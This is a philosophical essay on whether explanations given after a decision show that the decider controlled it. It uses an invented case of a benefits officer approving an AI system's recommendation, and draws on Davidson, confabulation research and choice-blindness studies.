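# Do explanations given after a decision show that the agent controlled it?

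## What explanation, decision and control mean

A post-hoc explanation is an account, given after a decision, of why the decider made it. People give such explanations to spouses, managers and courts, and institutions give them to the people whose lives they affect. Besides information, the audience often wants some assurance that the decider was in control, meaning, roughly, that the decision depended on the decider's own assessment of the case. Philosophers and psychologists disagree about whether an explanation can give that assurance. The disagreement matters more when officials decide with a software recommendation in front of them, because the person explaining the decision may have done very little of the deciding.

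In an invented case, a system at a benefits office compares a claimant's declared earnings with an employer's figures, finds a gap and recommends stopping the payment. An officer approves the recommendation and the payment stops that night. The claimant complains, and a week later the officer sends a clear and sensible reply. She explains that the declared earnings fell short of the employer's figures for three months in a row, that the claimant left two letters unanswered, and that the rules allow the office to stop a payment in those circumstances. Everything she writes about the file and the rules is correct.

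It is unclear what the officer did on the Monday. She may have opened the file, seen the gap and the unanswered letters, and approved the stop because of them. In that case, she would have overruled the system if the claimant had sent in payslips that cleared up the gap. Or she may have approved all sixty recommendations in her queue and opened this file for the first time when the complaint arrived. That would make hers a nominal review, meaning one in which the reviewer would have approved whatever the system recommended. She could write the same letter, word for word, in either case, and might well believe it.

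### Decision and execution

*Practical Reason* (Wallace and Kiesewetter, 2024) describes practical reason as the human capacity for resolving, through reflection, the question of what one is to do. Here, a person or a body makes a decision by settling that question, with or without reflection. If the definition required reflection, the officer who clears her queue without reading would not have decided anything, and the definition alone would settle any dispute about her control.

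Execution is the moment a decision takes effect. When someone decides to leave a party and leaves, there is little point in separating the decision from its execution. In an office, the two happen at different times. The officer decides at her desk, and the payment run carries out the decision some hours later. In between, a colleague could still catch a mistake. Her letter arrives after both, so it plays no part in the claimant's losing the money that week.

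Her approval is also an AI-assisted decision, one in which a person or body acts on a score, recommendation or text that an AI system produced. The term applies regardless of how much assistance she took.

### Three kinds of reasons

Alvarez (2009), in *How many kinds of reasons?*, argued that there are three kinds of reasons rather than the usual two. A normative reason counts in favour of an action. A motivating reason is a consideration in the light of which the agent acted. An explanatory reason is whatever explains the action, and the agent may never have considered it. Gascón (2021), in *Why Did You Really Do It?*, used this distinction to interpret psychologists' findings that people misreport the causes of their own choices.

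Gascón uses the example of a voter to distinguish normative from motivating reasons. When asked why he chose a candidate, the voter cites her honesty and competence, and she is in fact the most honest and competent one standing. But he considered neither when deciding, and he knows he voted for her because they share a birthplace. Her honesty and competence are normative reasons, meaning good reasons to vote for her, while the shared birthplace is his motivating reason, the one he acted on.

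Officials can do the same thing. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016), a Chancellor introduces a tax on sugary drinks. The tax will reduce child obesity, which is a reason to introduce it, but the Chancellor is corrupt and acts because it will help her husband's low-sugar drinks company. An honest Chancellor could introduce the same tax and issue the same press release.

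A reason can also explain what someone does without being their motive for doing it. Alvarez imagines Fred, who gives a lot of money to charity. His generosity explains why he gives, but it isn't the reason for which he gives. Angie misses a party because she forgot about it, but nobody decides to stay away for that reason. Gascón gives the example of a man who falls in the street because a car hits him, which explains the fall but gives him no motive for falling.

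Alvarez insists that these are roles a reason can play, and that the same fact can play several of them. For example, a nurse cites tomorrow's operation to justify a patient's fast, and the patient cites the same operation to explain turning down dinner. In the careful version of the officer's Monday, the gap in earnings plays all three roles. It favoured the stop, she acted in light of it, and it explains why she approved. In the careless version, the gap still favours the stop and probably explains why the system recommended one, but the officer approved it because she was clearing a queue.

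In an intermediate case, the officer trusts the system, treats its recommendation as a reason to stop the payment, and approves the stop for that reason. She then has a motivating reason, but her letter does not mention it.

The claimant will naturally read the letter as a reasons explanation, which cites the consideration the agent acted on. But the claimant can only check the letter against the file and the rules, and this can confirm only that it lists good normative reasons.

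### Confabulation, and two senses of "rationalisation"

If the letter misdescribes what happened on Monday, the officer may be confabulating rather than lying. To confabulate is to give a sincere but ill-grounded explanation of one's own choice or attitude. The voter is lying, because he knows about the birthplace. *Confabulation*, a post on a philosophy blog, describes a case close to the officer's. A member of a hiring panel recommends Tim over Arya, citing Tim's greater confidence and experience. Arya is Tim's equal on both counts, and the preference comes from the panel member's unconscious negative associations with Arya's ethnicity and appearance. The bias is harder to detect because the panel member believes the explanation.

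Bortolotti (2017), in *Stranger than Fiction*, discusses everyday confabulation, as opposed to the clinical kind found in some patients with memory loss. In a blog summary of the paper, she divides existing definitions into those that treat confabulations as false beliefs and those that treat them as ill-grounded ones. Jefferson (2018), in *Confabulation, Rationalisation and Morality*, points out that a confabulator is normally wrong but could give an accurate account of the past by accident. Poor grounding is therefore a better criterion than falsity, which would exclude the lucky guess even though the guesser knows no more about her own mind than someone who guesses wrong.

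Two literatures use "rationalisation" for nearly opposite things. Donald Davidson (2001), in an essay from 1963 reprinted in *Essays on Actions and Events*, applies it to any explanation of an action that gives the agent's reason for doing it, with no suggestion of excuse-making. A reason rationalises an action when it lets us see what the agent saw in it. Gascón takes the everyday sense, which psychologists also use, from the philosopher Robert Audi. Someone who rationalises in this sense offers one or more reasons that present the action as at least prima facie rational, but do not explain why the agent did it. A man who avoids peppers because he dislikes them, but says he does it for his health, is rationalising in this second sense.

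The officer's letter is a rationalisation in Davidson's sense only if it gives the reason she acted on, and in Audi's sense only if it doesn't. From here on, this report uses the word slightly more loosely than psychologists do, to mean a justification that someone constructs after the act. It drops Audi's last condition, that the justification must not explain the act, because with a letter like the officer's, usually nobody yet knows whether it does.

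Rationalisation and confabulation overlap, but Jefferson distinguishes them by their purpose. Rationalisation is mainly an attempt to justify oneself, and confabulation an attempt to explain oneself. She imagines walking past a beggar in icy rain and then watching a friend stop and give him money. She could say that she gave nothing because it was cold and her wallet was awkward to reach, and add that this was the right thing to do anyway, since he would have spent the money on drugs. With the remark about drugs, she would be justifying her choice without claiming to explain it. More commonly, she thinks, people claim that the justification was also their reason at the time, and then they may be confabulating as well. Jefferson observes that it takes a special kind of detachment to offer a justification without making that claim. It is hard to imagine the officer writing to the claimant that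 she stopped the payment without looking at the case, but has since checked and found that the stop was correct.

### Control

Control is the capacity an agent exercises when it makes the outcome of a decision fit its own assessment of the case, so that relevant changes in the case would have changed the outcome.

The reference to the agent's own assessment is essential. If the claimant's declared earnings had matched the employer's figures, the system would presumably have recommended nothing and the payment would have continued. So the outcome depended on the facts even on the careless Monday. But the dependence ran through the software and bypassed the officer. She had control only if she would have turned down the recommendation had the file, as she judged it, called for that. (One might still say that the office had control, through the system it chose and the checks it put around it.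 That is a question about a different agent.)

A good match between outcome and case isn't enough to show control either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes someone who glances at a stopped clock showing five, leaves for an appointment, and is on time because it happens to be five. On the usual reading, the actual time did not guide this person. Similarly, an officer who approves everything the system recommends will be right whenever the system is, even if the facts of the case don't guide the officer.

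Controlling an outcome takes more than causing it. Davidson describes a man who flips a switch to light a room and unknowingly alerts a prowler that he is home. If this frightened the prowler, the man caused the fright, but he hadn't considered the prowler in any assessment he made. The officer's click caused the payment to stop in both versions of the Monday, so proof that she clicked doesn't show which version happened.

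Showing that someone is responsible for an outcome does not show that she decided on it or controlled it. We may reasonably blame Angie for missing the party although she never decided to miss it. An office may hold its officer answerable for every stop that carries her name, and she may be most at fault for the stops she did not control, because it was her job to look at the file.

Justification is the easiest of these to confuse with control, because a good letter supplies so much of it. Gascón mentions a person who can argue that her choice of career was good, citing the job prospects and her own character, without remembering why she chose it. He thinks this is legitimate, and that we should mostly judge justifications on their own merits, by asking whether the stated reasons are true and whether the speaker applies them consistently to similar cases. He allows exceptions, such as a man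 who throws a punch in anger and by luck knocks his victim out of the path of a bus. That man can hardly justify the punch by saying that he saved a life. Control without justification is also possible. Othello, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example of a man who acts on a false belief, kills Desdemona because he believes she is unfaithful. His act fits his assessment of the case, but the assessment is wrong and no reason favours the killing.

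### Truth, access and control

That leaves three questions about the officer's letter. The question of truth is whether its account of why she approved the stop is correct. The question of access is whether she knows why she approved it in a way that a colleague with the same file and public evidence could not. Philosophers call this introspective access. The question of control is whether her approval depended on her own assessment of the claimant's case.

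Small changes to the story lead to different combinations of answers. Suppose she writes, "I approved it because I approve everything." Her explanation is true and she may know it from the inside, but she had no control. Suppose instead that she weighed the file properly and would have refused a weak case, and that the unanswered letters were decisive, but a week later she sincerely remembers the earnings gap as the deciding factor. She had control, but her explanation is false. Or suppose she remembers nothing of the Monday, rereads the file, and correctly concludes that the earnings gap must have persuaded her. Her explanation is true, but she inferred it from the file, as her colleague could have done. The voter knows exactly why he voted as he did, and would have voted differently if the candidate had come from somewhere else, so he has both access and control even though his explanation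 is false.

These cases show only that the answers can diverge, not how often they do or whether a good answer to one question is decent evidence about another. There are four competing views on whether an explanation is evidence of control. Davidson's theory that the reasons people act on are causes of their actions suggests that an agent who gives her real reason thereby shows that she controlled what she did. In a 1977 review of experiments, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson concluded that people largely infer their reasons after the choice, much as an onlooker would, which makes the explanation weak evidence of how they chose. Some philosophers understand control as reasons-responsiveness, a decision process's ability to recognise relevant reasons and change its output when they change. They hold that one must test for this ability separately, whatever the agent says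 afterwards. Finally, some writers argue that giving a reason, even an inaccurate one, puts pressure on a person to act on it next time and so builds control over later decisions.

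## The view that giving one's reason shows control

If the officer stopped the payment because of the gap in earnings, then her interpretation of the gap affected what happened to the claimant. This is the simplest argument for treating an explanation as evidence of control, and it rests on two assumptions. The first is that the "because" is causal, so a true explanation names something that made a difference. The second is that people know their own reasons well enough that the explanations they give are usually true. Davidson defended the first assumption in his 1963 essay "Actions, Reasons, and Causes". Elizabeth Anscombe, in *Intention* (1957), and Richard Moran, in a 2001 book, offered accounts of how people know what they are doing and why.

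### Reasons as causes

Davidson began by observing that someone can have a reason to do something, and do it, without doing it for that reason. His opponents also had to account for this. A man may exercise, want to lose weight and believe that exercise will help, yet go to the gym only to see a friend. If he exercises *because* he wants to lose weight, something more must be true, and Davidson proposed that the desire and the belief must have caused him to exercise.

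He called such a pair a primary reason. It consists of a "pro attitude" towards some kind of action and a belief that the action in question is of that kind. The attitude may be anything from a sense of duty to a passing fancy. The officer's primary reason might be a wish to apply the rules together with a belief that stopping this payment would apply them. A clerk who clears her queue without reading it may also wish to apply the rules, and may assume that each click does so, but this doesn't establish that the wish had anything to do with her clicking.

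Many of Davidson's contemporaries were convinced that reasons could not be causes. *Reasons, actions, and the will*, a chapter on the history of the debate, explains that, on their view, even "Gilbert knelt because he had decided to propose to Gertrude" did not cite the decision as a cause of the kneeling. They thought that a reason explains an action by redescribing it so that it fits a familiar pattern. In an example from A. I. Melden, a driver raises his arm, and the movement makes sense once we learn that he is signalling a turn. Davidson agreed that reasons redescribe actions but thought that this left the "because" unexplained. The driver may be near a turn, know that he ought to signal, know how to do it, and still raise his arm for some unrelated reason. Fitting the reason and the action into a pattern does not show whether one led to the other. Davidson thought causation was the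 best available account because the alternatives left the connection between reason and action a mystery.

One objection was that causes require laws, and nobody knows a law connecting reasons with actions. Davidson replied that he could be certain a rock broke a window because he saw it happen, even if he could not predict which blows will break which windows. A causal claim implies that some law covers the case, perhaps one in neurological or physical terms, but we need not know what it is. So the officer can know why she stopped one payment without having a theory of her own behaviour. But the claimant wants to know what she would have done with a different file, and he can learn little about that from a causal claim about one file.

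Melden also worried that if desires cause our conduct, we are helpless victims of whatever goes on inside us. Davidson answered that some causes have no agent behind them, and that these include states of a person that are both reasons and causes, and that make certain events free and intentional actions. If he is right, an officer who gives her real reason names what makes the approval her own action, and it is hard to see how an explanation could be more closely linked to control.

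### Knowing without looking

Anscombe defined intentional actions as those to which a certain sense of the question "Why?" applies. She saw that the definition could easily be circular, because not every "Why?" asks for a reason. "I knocked the cup off the table because I was startled" answers a "Why?" about something a person did, but being startled was not her reason for doing it. So Anscombe looked at how people can refuse the question, for example by saying, "I did not know I was doing that." The same action has many descriptions, and a person may know what she is doing under some of them but not others. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* explains that the question also fails to apply if the agent knows what she is doing only by observation, as a bystander would.

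On the careless Monday, the officer knew that she was clearing her queue but not that she was stopping this claimant's payment. If someone had asked her that evening why she had stopped it, the honest answer would have been that she didn't know she had, and she would have had to check the screen to find out. On the careful Monday, she could have answered at once. A prompt answer, given without checking, is therefore decent evidence that she acted intentionally under the description the claimant cares about, which is stopping his payment. His letter doesn't provide that evidence, because it was written a week later by someone with the file open.

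Davidson agreed that people usually know their reasons without evidence, and that it seldom makes sense to ask them how they know, but he did not think this made them infallible. You might have two motives for poisoning Charles, who is in pain: mercy, and a wish to be rid of him. You could be mistaken about which one moved you, particularly since you would much prefer it to have been mercy. An official who could have acted either on the rules or on a wish to get home could make a similar mistake, with less at stake. Davidson also noticed a milder effect of hindsight. What emerges afterwards as *the* reason was often one consideration among many at the time.

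### Making up one's mind

Moran explains why people can state their reasons without evidence by appealing to what philosophers call transparency, which means answering a question about your mind by answering one about the world. *Confabulation and rational obligations for self-knowledge* (Keeling 2018) gives the example of being asked what you believe the capital of Nicaragua to be. You think about Nicaragua, or look up its capital, rather than searching your mind for a belief. When you conclude that the capital is Managua, you know what you believe. You also know why you believe it, since you have just settled the question by relying on a website or a well-informed friend. For Moran, being able to do this is part of being rational, and we sometimes insist that a person be in a position "to speak for his feelings and convictions".

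On this view, explaining a belief one currently holds is very closely connected to controlling it. A person states her reasons by weighing them, and her belief depends on that weighing. Suppose she believes the answer to a question is a certain city because a website said so. If the website had given a different city, she would have believed something different and given a different answer.

Past decisions are different, because later reasoning cannot have produced them. The officer had given her approval by Monday evening. Suppose that the following week, to answer the claimant, she opens the file, asks herself whether a three-month gap in earnings is a good reason to stop a payment, and decides that it is. She can speak for this view with full authority, but she has just made a new decision on the same file, even if her answer looks like a report of Monday's. She may not notice the difference,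 because she weighs the same considerations and reaches the same conclusion as she would have if she had done the work on time. Experimenters have induced something like this by secretly reversing people's answers to moral questions. Keeling recounts that some participants then gave reasons for the view they had originally rejected.

Moran's defender can reply that if the officer knew her reason on Monday, she can remember it later. Often she can, but she then has the authority of a witness to her own past, and she may have forgotten her reason, since this file was one of sixty.

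### What confabulation might show about access

Keeling argues that confabulation, if anything, mildly supports the view that we have special access to our reasons, even though it seems to undermine it. She starts from three features of the way people confabulate about their attitudes. First, they give reasons rather than mere causes. People who prefer one of several identical pairs of stockings, for example, mention the knit and never the pair's position on the table. Second, they do this even when experimenters assure them that nobody will read the answer. Third, they invent reasons more readily for themselves than for other people. Keeling admits that nobody has tested this last claim directly, but she thinks related experiments support it.

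On the usual theory, people infer their own reasons much as they would infer a stranger's, and sometimes get them wrong. Keeling thinks this leaves the difference between self and others unexplained. A defender might reply that we have extra evidence about ourselves, such as feelings and stray thoughts, which leads us astray, but much of that evidence should discourage us from inventing reasons. The person with the stockings, for example, can't remember weighing anything up, and the pairs look the same to her. Embarrassment at answering "I don't know" doesn't explain the difference either, since people also invent reasons without an audience.

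Keeling's own explanation is that people want to have met an obligation to know, and be able to give, their reasons for holding their attitudes. If you asked a friend why she prefers the branded yoghurt, she might say that the advertising made it look like something sophisticated people eat and that she wants to be sophisticated. Even if this were true, you would still feel that she ought to have said something about the taste. Keeling suggests that when people have no reason to offer, their wish to have met the obligation leads them to overrate any sign that they had a reason and to overlook signs that they did not.

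If people generally take themselves to be under this obligation, the argument goes, the simplest and most charitable view is that they are. An account like Moran's, on which a rational agent should be able to speak for her attitudes, predicts such an obligation, and the inferential theory does not. So confabulation gives us at least some reason to believe that we have distinctive access to why we hold our attitudes.

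The step from obligation to access is the weak one, because people can be expected to do something they have no reliable way of doing. Keeling allows that self-knowledge may be no more reliable than knowledge of others, but says it could still differ in kind. That difference may be enough for a philosopher of mind, but the claimant needs reliability. Her account also gives him a new reason for caution. Officials are under a heavier obligation than most people to have had reasons for what they did, so if the wish to have met that obligation produces confabulation, we should expect a good deal of it in letters like the officer's.

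### The climber who lets go

Even if the agent is right about her reason, that reason can cause what she does without her controlling it. Davidson himself gave the best-known example in his 1973 essay "Freedom to Act". A climber is holding another man on a rope. He wants to be rid of the weight and danger, and knows he could do this by loosening his hold. The thought so unnerves him that his hands loosen and the other man falls. The climber never chose to let go, and did not do it intentionally.

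The climber had a pro attitude and a matching belief, and together they caused the movement they gave him a reason to make. At the inquest he could say, "I lost my hold because I wanted to be rid of him", and this would be a true statement of the cause. But anyone who didn't know that nerves had made him lose his hold would think he was confessing to letting go on purpose.

Philosophers call this a deviant causal chain. In the climber's case the deviance is *basic*, because the chain goes wrong between the mental state and the movement. The deviance is *consequential* when the chain goes wrong later, between the movement and the result. Davidson borrowed an example of this from Daniel Bennett, in which a man shoots at his victim and misses, but the noise stampedes a herd of wild pigs that trample the victim to death. Similarly, suppose the officer reads the file, decides to stop the payment,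 and enters the stop against the wrong account. The account belongs to the claimant's wife, and the software suspends every claim linked to it, including his. The officer had a good reason for wanting the payment stopped, and that reason indirectly caused the stop, but like the man who fired the shot, she did not control the result.

One could insist that the climber's wish was not the reason *for which* he let go, so his explanation correctly states a cause but is false as a reasons explanation. Davidson would agree, since he held that attitudes rationalise an action only if they cause it in the right way. This preserves the link between true reasons explanations and intentional action, but only by making the right kind of causation a condition of their truth. A listener then can't tell from the explanation alone whether it is true, and must also find out how the reason led to the action.

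### Attempts to say what the right way is

Davidson considered David Armstrong's proposal that the chain of events must roughly follow the agent's practical reasoning. This would rule out the marksman whose shot misses but stampedes wild pigs that trample his victim, because he had reasoned that the bullet would hit. Davidson was unsure whether the proposal could handle every case of this kind, and he thought it failed for the climber who wants to be rid of the man on his rope and is so unnerved by this wish that he loosens his hold. Requiring the climber's wish to first cause a further wish to loosen his hold wouldn't help, because we could then ask how the further wish caused the loosening. Davidson wrote that he despaired of spelling out the right way for attitudes to cause an action. He still believed that freedom to act is a causal power, but one that nobody could define by listing the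 causes.

Alfred Mele and Paul Moser were more optimistic, and required that the agent follow a plan contained in her intention. Di Nucci (2013), in *Action, Deviance, and Guidance*, objects that this only replaces the original intention with a more specific one, which new accidents can satisfy. For example, a marksman might plan to kill someone by hitting the chest, and the bullet might hit a bulletproof vest and knock the victim onto a knife. Following a plan doesn't guarantee control, however detailed the plan is. In another of Di Nucci's cases, a bullet follows exactly the path the gunman planned, but only because an invisible superhero grabs it halfway and steers it.

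Markus Schlosser suggested that the reason must cause the movement in virtue of its content, meaning what the agent wants or intends. The climber's nervousness has no such content, so his reason does not cause the movement in the required way. Di Nucci replies that the content matters at every step. The climber became nervous because he intended to drop a man, and he would probably have felt calmer if he had intended to have a drink after the climb. The reply shows that Schlosser's wording is too loose, but I doubt that it removes the distinction he wanted to draw. Di Nucci concedes that the climber does not loosen his hold in the light of his nervousness.

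In *The Shape of Agency*, Shepherd (2021) asks whether the causal chain is normal for the agent, rather than looking for a special ingredient in it. On his account, the agent's plan must be among the causes of what she does. Her degree of success must lie within her normal range for circumstances like these. And that kind of causal chain must lead to that degree of success often enough when it occurs in such circumstances. The climber fails this last condition because a fit of nerves, which might as easily have made his hands clench, does not regularly lead him to do what he plans.

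Much depends on what counts as "circumstances like these". Shepherd imagines Tormund, who is anxious but well rested. If he succeeds, his success looks like a fluke when compared only with other occasions when he was anxious, but normal when compared only with occasions when he was well rested. Shepherd proposes starting from the actual situation, including everything causally relevant about it, and then asking how things would go across variations on it. For the officer, that means asking how her reading of a file affects her decisions late in a long queue, with a recommendation already on the screen, rather than how well she does with a single file on a quiet morning.

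A harder case for this account is a climber whose grip is so loose that anything he does will drop the rope, so nerves would lead to success every time. Shepherd first replies that the case needs more detail. If the climber planned to let go in a particular way, his behaviour may not have matched the plan, in which case he succeeded despite having little control. This reply seems right, but it depends on the climber having had a fairly specific plan.

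Di Nucci would rather give up causalism, the view that an action is intentional because suitable mental states caused it. He points out that every deviant case strikes us as deviant because control is missing. If control is necessary for intentional action, then causation by the right beliefs and desires cannot be sufficient. He admits that a causalist may find some other way to accommodate our intuitions about control. He also accepts that intentions may play some causal part in action, but he rejects defining action by them. He recommends starting instead from control, in Harry Frankfurt's sense of a readiness to step in and correct what one is doing.

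Shepherd cites Di Nucci as someone who gives up too soon. I think this is a fair criticism of the general argument, because a causalist can include control in the account of what makes a causal chain normal. But the dispute hardly matters for the officer's letter, because both philosophers accept that a person's reasons can cause the outcome she wanted without her controlling it.

### How the reason has to have worked

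So to infer control from a true explanation, we need a further premise about how the reason worked. Deviant chains show that this premise must cover how the agent's assessment led to the outcome. An example from Phillips (2021), *From the agent's point of view*, shows that it must also cover how the case led to the assessment. Liz needs a Jersey cow and goes to the market in Hereford because she believes they have Jerseys there. They do, but a friend had told her about Jerseys in Hertford, and she later mixed up the two towns. She acted on her belief in the ordinary way, and the belief was true. Yet Phillips denies that she went to Hereford because they have Jerseys there, since her belief was not sensitive to that fact.

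An officer could do the same by reading the earnings figures from the file next to the claimant's, if that file happened to show the same gap. She would be right about the gap and that she had acted on it. But no payslip in the claimant's file could have changed her mind, because she wasn't looking at his file.

Davidson also discusses people who do something for their own reasons when other forces would have brought it about anyway. He says that whether they do it intentionally still depends on them. That is a reasonable claim about freedom, but it is little help to a claimant whose payment would have stopped whatever the officer thought of his file.

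A true letter is still useful evidence. If the officer acted on the gap in earnings, she must have known about it, which rules out the Monday when she approved sixty recommendations without reading them. But she might still have read the file and approved the stop because of the gap, while being disposed to approve it even without the gap because the system recommended it.

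## The view that reasons are inferred after the choice

The officer could write a true letter with no memory of the Monday, by working out what would lead an officer to stop a payment like this one. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that people ordinarily explain their choices in roughly this way, even seconds after making them. If so, the claimant can learn from the letter what usually makes officers stop payments, but little about what happened on the Monday.

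### Common theories of behaviour

Nisbett and Wilson reviewed earlier experiments, ran a series of small ones of their own, and concluded that people often cannot report accurately how something affected a judgment or choice. They argued that people who try may just judge how plausible it is that such a thing would have such an effect, without consulting any memory of the process. When people are right, on this view, it is because the theory they applied happened to fit the case. Correct and incorrect explanations therefore come from the same process, and either may feel like introspection to the person giving it.

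Most of these theories are widely shared. People learn some as rules, such as that drivers stop because the light has changed, and others as looser expectations, such as how a gift of flowers will affect someone. If you ask a man why he enjoyed a party, he may answer that he liked the people there. Nisbett and Wilson suspect that he has asked himself why people generally enjoy parties, and then quickly checked that nobody he strongly disliked was there. On this account, that check is the only advantage he has over a stranger in explaining his enjoyment.

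The theory does not imply that explanations are usually false. Nisbett and Wilson expected people to be right when the real cause was easy to notice and seemed a plausible cause of the effect. A three-month gap in earnings meets both conditions, so the officer's letter has a good chance of being true. But it would have had the same chance if a colleague had written it for her. Nisbett and Wilson therefore wanted researchers to stop treating a correct report as proof of awareness. They proposed that a person is aware of what influenced her only if she reports it more accurately than observers who have only a general description of the situation.

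Nisbett and Wilson also expected explanations to get worse with time. In most of the experiments, the researchers asked their questions within minutes. Later, people may forget that the real cause was present, or remember a cause that wasn't, and their explanations should become more stereotyped. Nisbett and Wilson describe a 1973 experiment in which George Goethals and Richard Reckman recorded high school students' opinions on busing children to integrate schools. A week or two later, the students discussed busing in small groups, where a well-prepared accomplice argued against whatever the others believed. Many changed their minds. When the researchers then asked for their original opinions, and warned that they would check, students who had supported busing recalled, on average, having opposed it. None of the students said the discussion had changed their view. An officer who came to believe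 during the week after Monday's stop that it was justified could similarly misremember what they thought on Monday.

### Stockings and electric shocks

In their best-known study, Nisbett and Wilson set up what looked like a consumer survey and asked 52 passers-by which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical. People preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one, but nobody mentioned position when asked for their reasons. When asked directly whether position could have had an effect, almost everyone denied it. The researchers found the effect by accident, while trying and failing to influence shoppers with the smell of the garments.

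The psychologists Ben Newell and David Shanks objected to the usual reading of this study in a 2014 critical review, "Unconscious Influences on Decision Making". A shopper who works from left to right, and switches to each new pair so long as it seems no worse than the last, will end up choosing the rightmost pair. She acts on her impression of the stockings' quality at every step, and position matters only because it sets the order in which she looks. If shoppers chose this way, those who mentioned quality were correctly reporting the immediate cause of their choice, and the researchers were asking about a more distant one. Nisbett and Wilson had also guessed that a habit of "shopping around" might be responsible.

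This is a good objection to calling the shoppers' answers pure invention, but it doesn't make the answers adequate. A shopper who says she chose the fourth pair for its knit implies that its knit was better than that of the other three, when all four were the same. She knows that she was judging quality, but not what led her to judge that pair the best.

In the shock study, people made the opposite mistake and reported an influence that did not exist. Nisbett and Wilson asked 75 male psychology students to predict how much electric shock they would accept in an experiment. Some read a description that promised "no permanent damage", and the others read it without those words. The promise made no difference to the predictions, but a majority of those who had read it said it had affected them, and over 80% of that majority said it had made them willing to take more. Students who hadn't read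 it made the same mistake about how it would have affected them. Both groups seem to have answered on the assumption that a promise of safety ought to reassure people.

Newell and Shanks's point about immediate and distant causes doesn't help here, because the promise wasn't a cause at all. The shock study's weakness is that a student asked whether a particular phrase affected him may infer that it was supposed to. Nisbett and Wilson admitted that such pressure might have influenced some of their results. *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) goes much further, concluding that Nisbett and Wilson's data do not hold up under an analysis of demand characteristics, the cues from which participants work out what a researcher expects. It also calls their review of earlier research selective and incomplete.

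Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged that they had looked for situations in which they thought people would be wrong about their reasons, although they were poor at predicting which situations these would be. So nobody can use their studies to estimate how often people are wrong about their reasons in daily life. They also did not claim that accuracy was impossible, and allowed that people might do better if a researcher interrupted them in the middle of a choice or coached them in introspection beforehand.

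### Comparing people with observers

Their boldest prediction was that people are generally no better at explaining their own judgments than observers are. Nisbett tested it with Nancy Bellows by asking women to read a woman's long job application to a crisis centre. The researchers varied whether participants read that the applicant was attractive, had excellent academic credentials, had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk or had been in a serious car accident, and whether they expected to meet her. The participants rated the applicant and said how much each of these five factors had influenced them. Other people, who saw no application, predicted how much factors like these would influence a judgment.

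The table gives the correlations that Nisbett and Wilson report, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no relation.

| Judgment of the applicant | Participants' reports against observers' predictions | Participants' reports against the real effects |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Liking | 0.89 | −0.31 |
| Sympathy towards clients | 0.84 | 0.14 |
| Flexibility | 0.77 | 0.11 |

Participants accurately reported what influenced their judgments of intelligence, where the importance of academic credentials is common knowledge, but were very inaccurate about their other judgments. Observers' answers closely matched theirs throughout. Nisbett and Wilson thought it very unlikely that the two groups had reached such similar answers in different ways.

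The correlations support this inference less strongly than they appear to. Each one compares group averages across only five details. One woman might know that the spilled coffee put her off the applicant, and another that it made her warm to the applicant, but the average would hide what both knew. On intelligence, the observers' predictions correlated with the real effects at 0.98, so even a participant with perfect access could hardly have done better. Participants and observers may agree because they apply a common theory, but they may also agree because both give the answer they think the researcher wants, which *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* treats as a confound.

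### Swapped photographs

Nisbett and Wilson could show that a group's reports were wrong on average, but they could seldom show that a particular person's report was wrong. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) used a card trick to show that individual reports were wrong in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*. They showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. After some choices, the experimenter slid the chosen photograph across the table and asked the participant to explain the choice. In three of the fifteen trials, he slid over the other woman's photograph instead.

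Participants noticed 13% of the 354 swaps when they happened, and no more than 26% even counting every swap that someone later claimed to have noticed. They noticed somewhat more when they had unlimited time to choose, but no more when the two faces looked very different. Of those who noticed nothing, 84% believed they would notice a trick like this if someone tried it on them. In *How something can be said about telling more than we can know*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006) repeated the experiment with 80 more people, who noticed 27.5% of the swaps. The researchers call the effect choice blindness, and found that it can change what people prefer later.

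Many participants explained a choice they hadn't made. Someone who had picked a blonde woman might give dark hair as his reason, which can't have been true. Raters who didn't know which explanations followed a swap found no difference in emotion, detail or certainty between explanations of real choices and explanations of swapped ones. This matters to the claimant because the officer's letter is confident and specific, and so were the explanations people gave for choices they hadn't made.

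Johansson and colleagues mention a "radical reading" of the result that casts doubt even on explanations of genuine choices. This reading goes well beyond the result, because two explanations can sound alike even if one person remembered her reason and the other made it up. Participants' explanations also sometimes reflected their original choice, as when a participant holding the picture of a solemn woman said he had chosen her because she smiled. Many other answers, such as that she had a nice face, would have fitted either photograph. Vogel writes in a Lund University thesis that researchers know very little about why people miss the swaps or how missing them leads to confabulation.

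Something similar can happen when the choice matters much more. *This is the person you selected* (2014) describes a case in which a witness picked one member of a police line-up and the official record named another. Neither the witness nor the defendant's solicitor objected at the time. The solicitor discovered the mistake two years later, while reviewing the tapes for an appeal.

### Asking how instead of why

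Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues (2013), in *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings*, suspected that Johansson and colleagues had asked the wrong question. If you hand someone a photograph and ask her why she chose it, she can answer by describing the photograph. Petitmengin and colleagues repeated the experiment with 30 students, but for one of each student's three swaps they placed the photograph face down and interviewed the student at length before turning it over. The interviewer had the student recall the moment when the two faces appeared, and asked what she had looked at first, what she did next, and how she knew she had decided, but never why she had made her choice.

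Students noticed 80% of the swaps after these interviews, which lasted 17 to 45 minutes, compared with 33% when they received the photograph and the usual question immediately, even though one would expect the delay to make detection harder. The students didn't know which choices an interview would follow, so they could not have prepared by studying those faces more carefully, and they took no longer to make those choices.

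The study has only about 25 swaps with an interview and fewer than 50 without. The interviewer also knew which photographs were wrong. Petitmengin and colleagues argue that he made no suggestions about the faces, and that others can check this in the transcripts. But an interviewer who knows about the swap could reveal his expectations in other ways, and it would have been better to use one who didn't know.

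The larger difficulty is that a student can notice a swap without knowing why she preferred the original face. The interviewer kept inviting the students to picture the faces again, and Petitmengin and colleagues themselves credit this repeated recall with the higher detection rate. A student who has pictured a face for half an hour will probably recognise that a different one is on the table. The students did give much fuller descriptions of how they chose. Some compared features one at a time, and others imagined meeting the woman and noted how they reacted. Their decision times give these descriptions a little independent support, since students who described an immediate choice had taken 1.2 seconds on average, and those who described a difficult one had taken 4.5. But nobody checked whether the features they mentioned had determined their choices.

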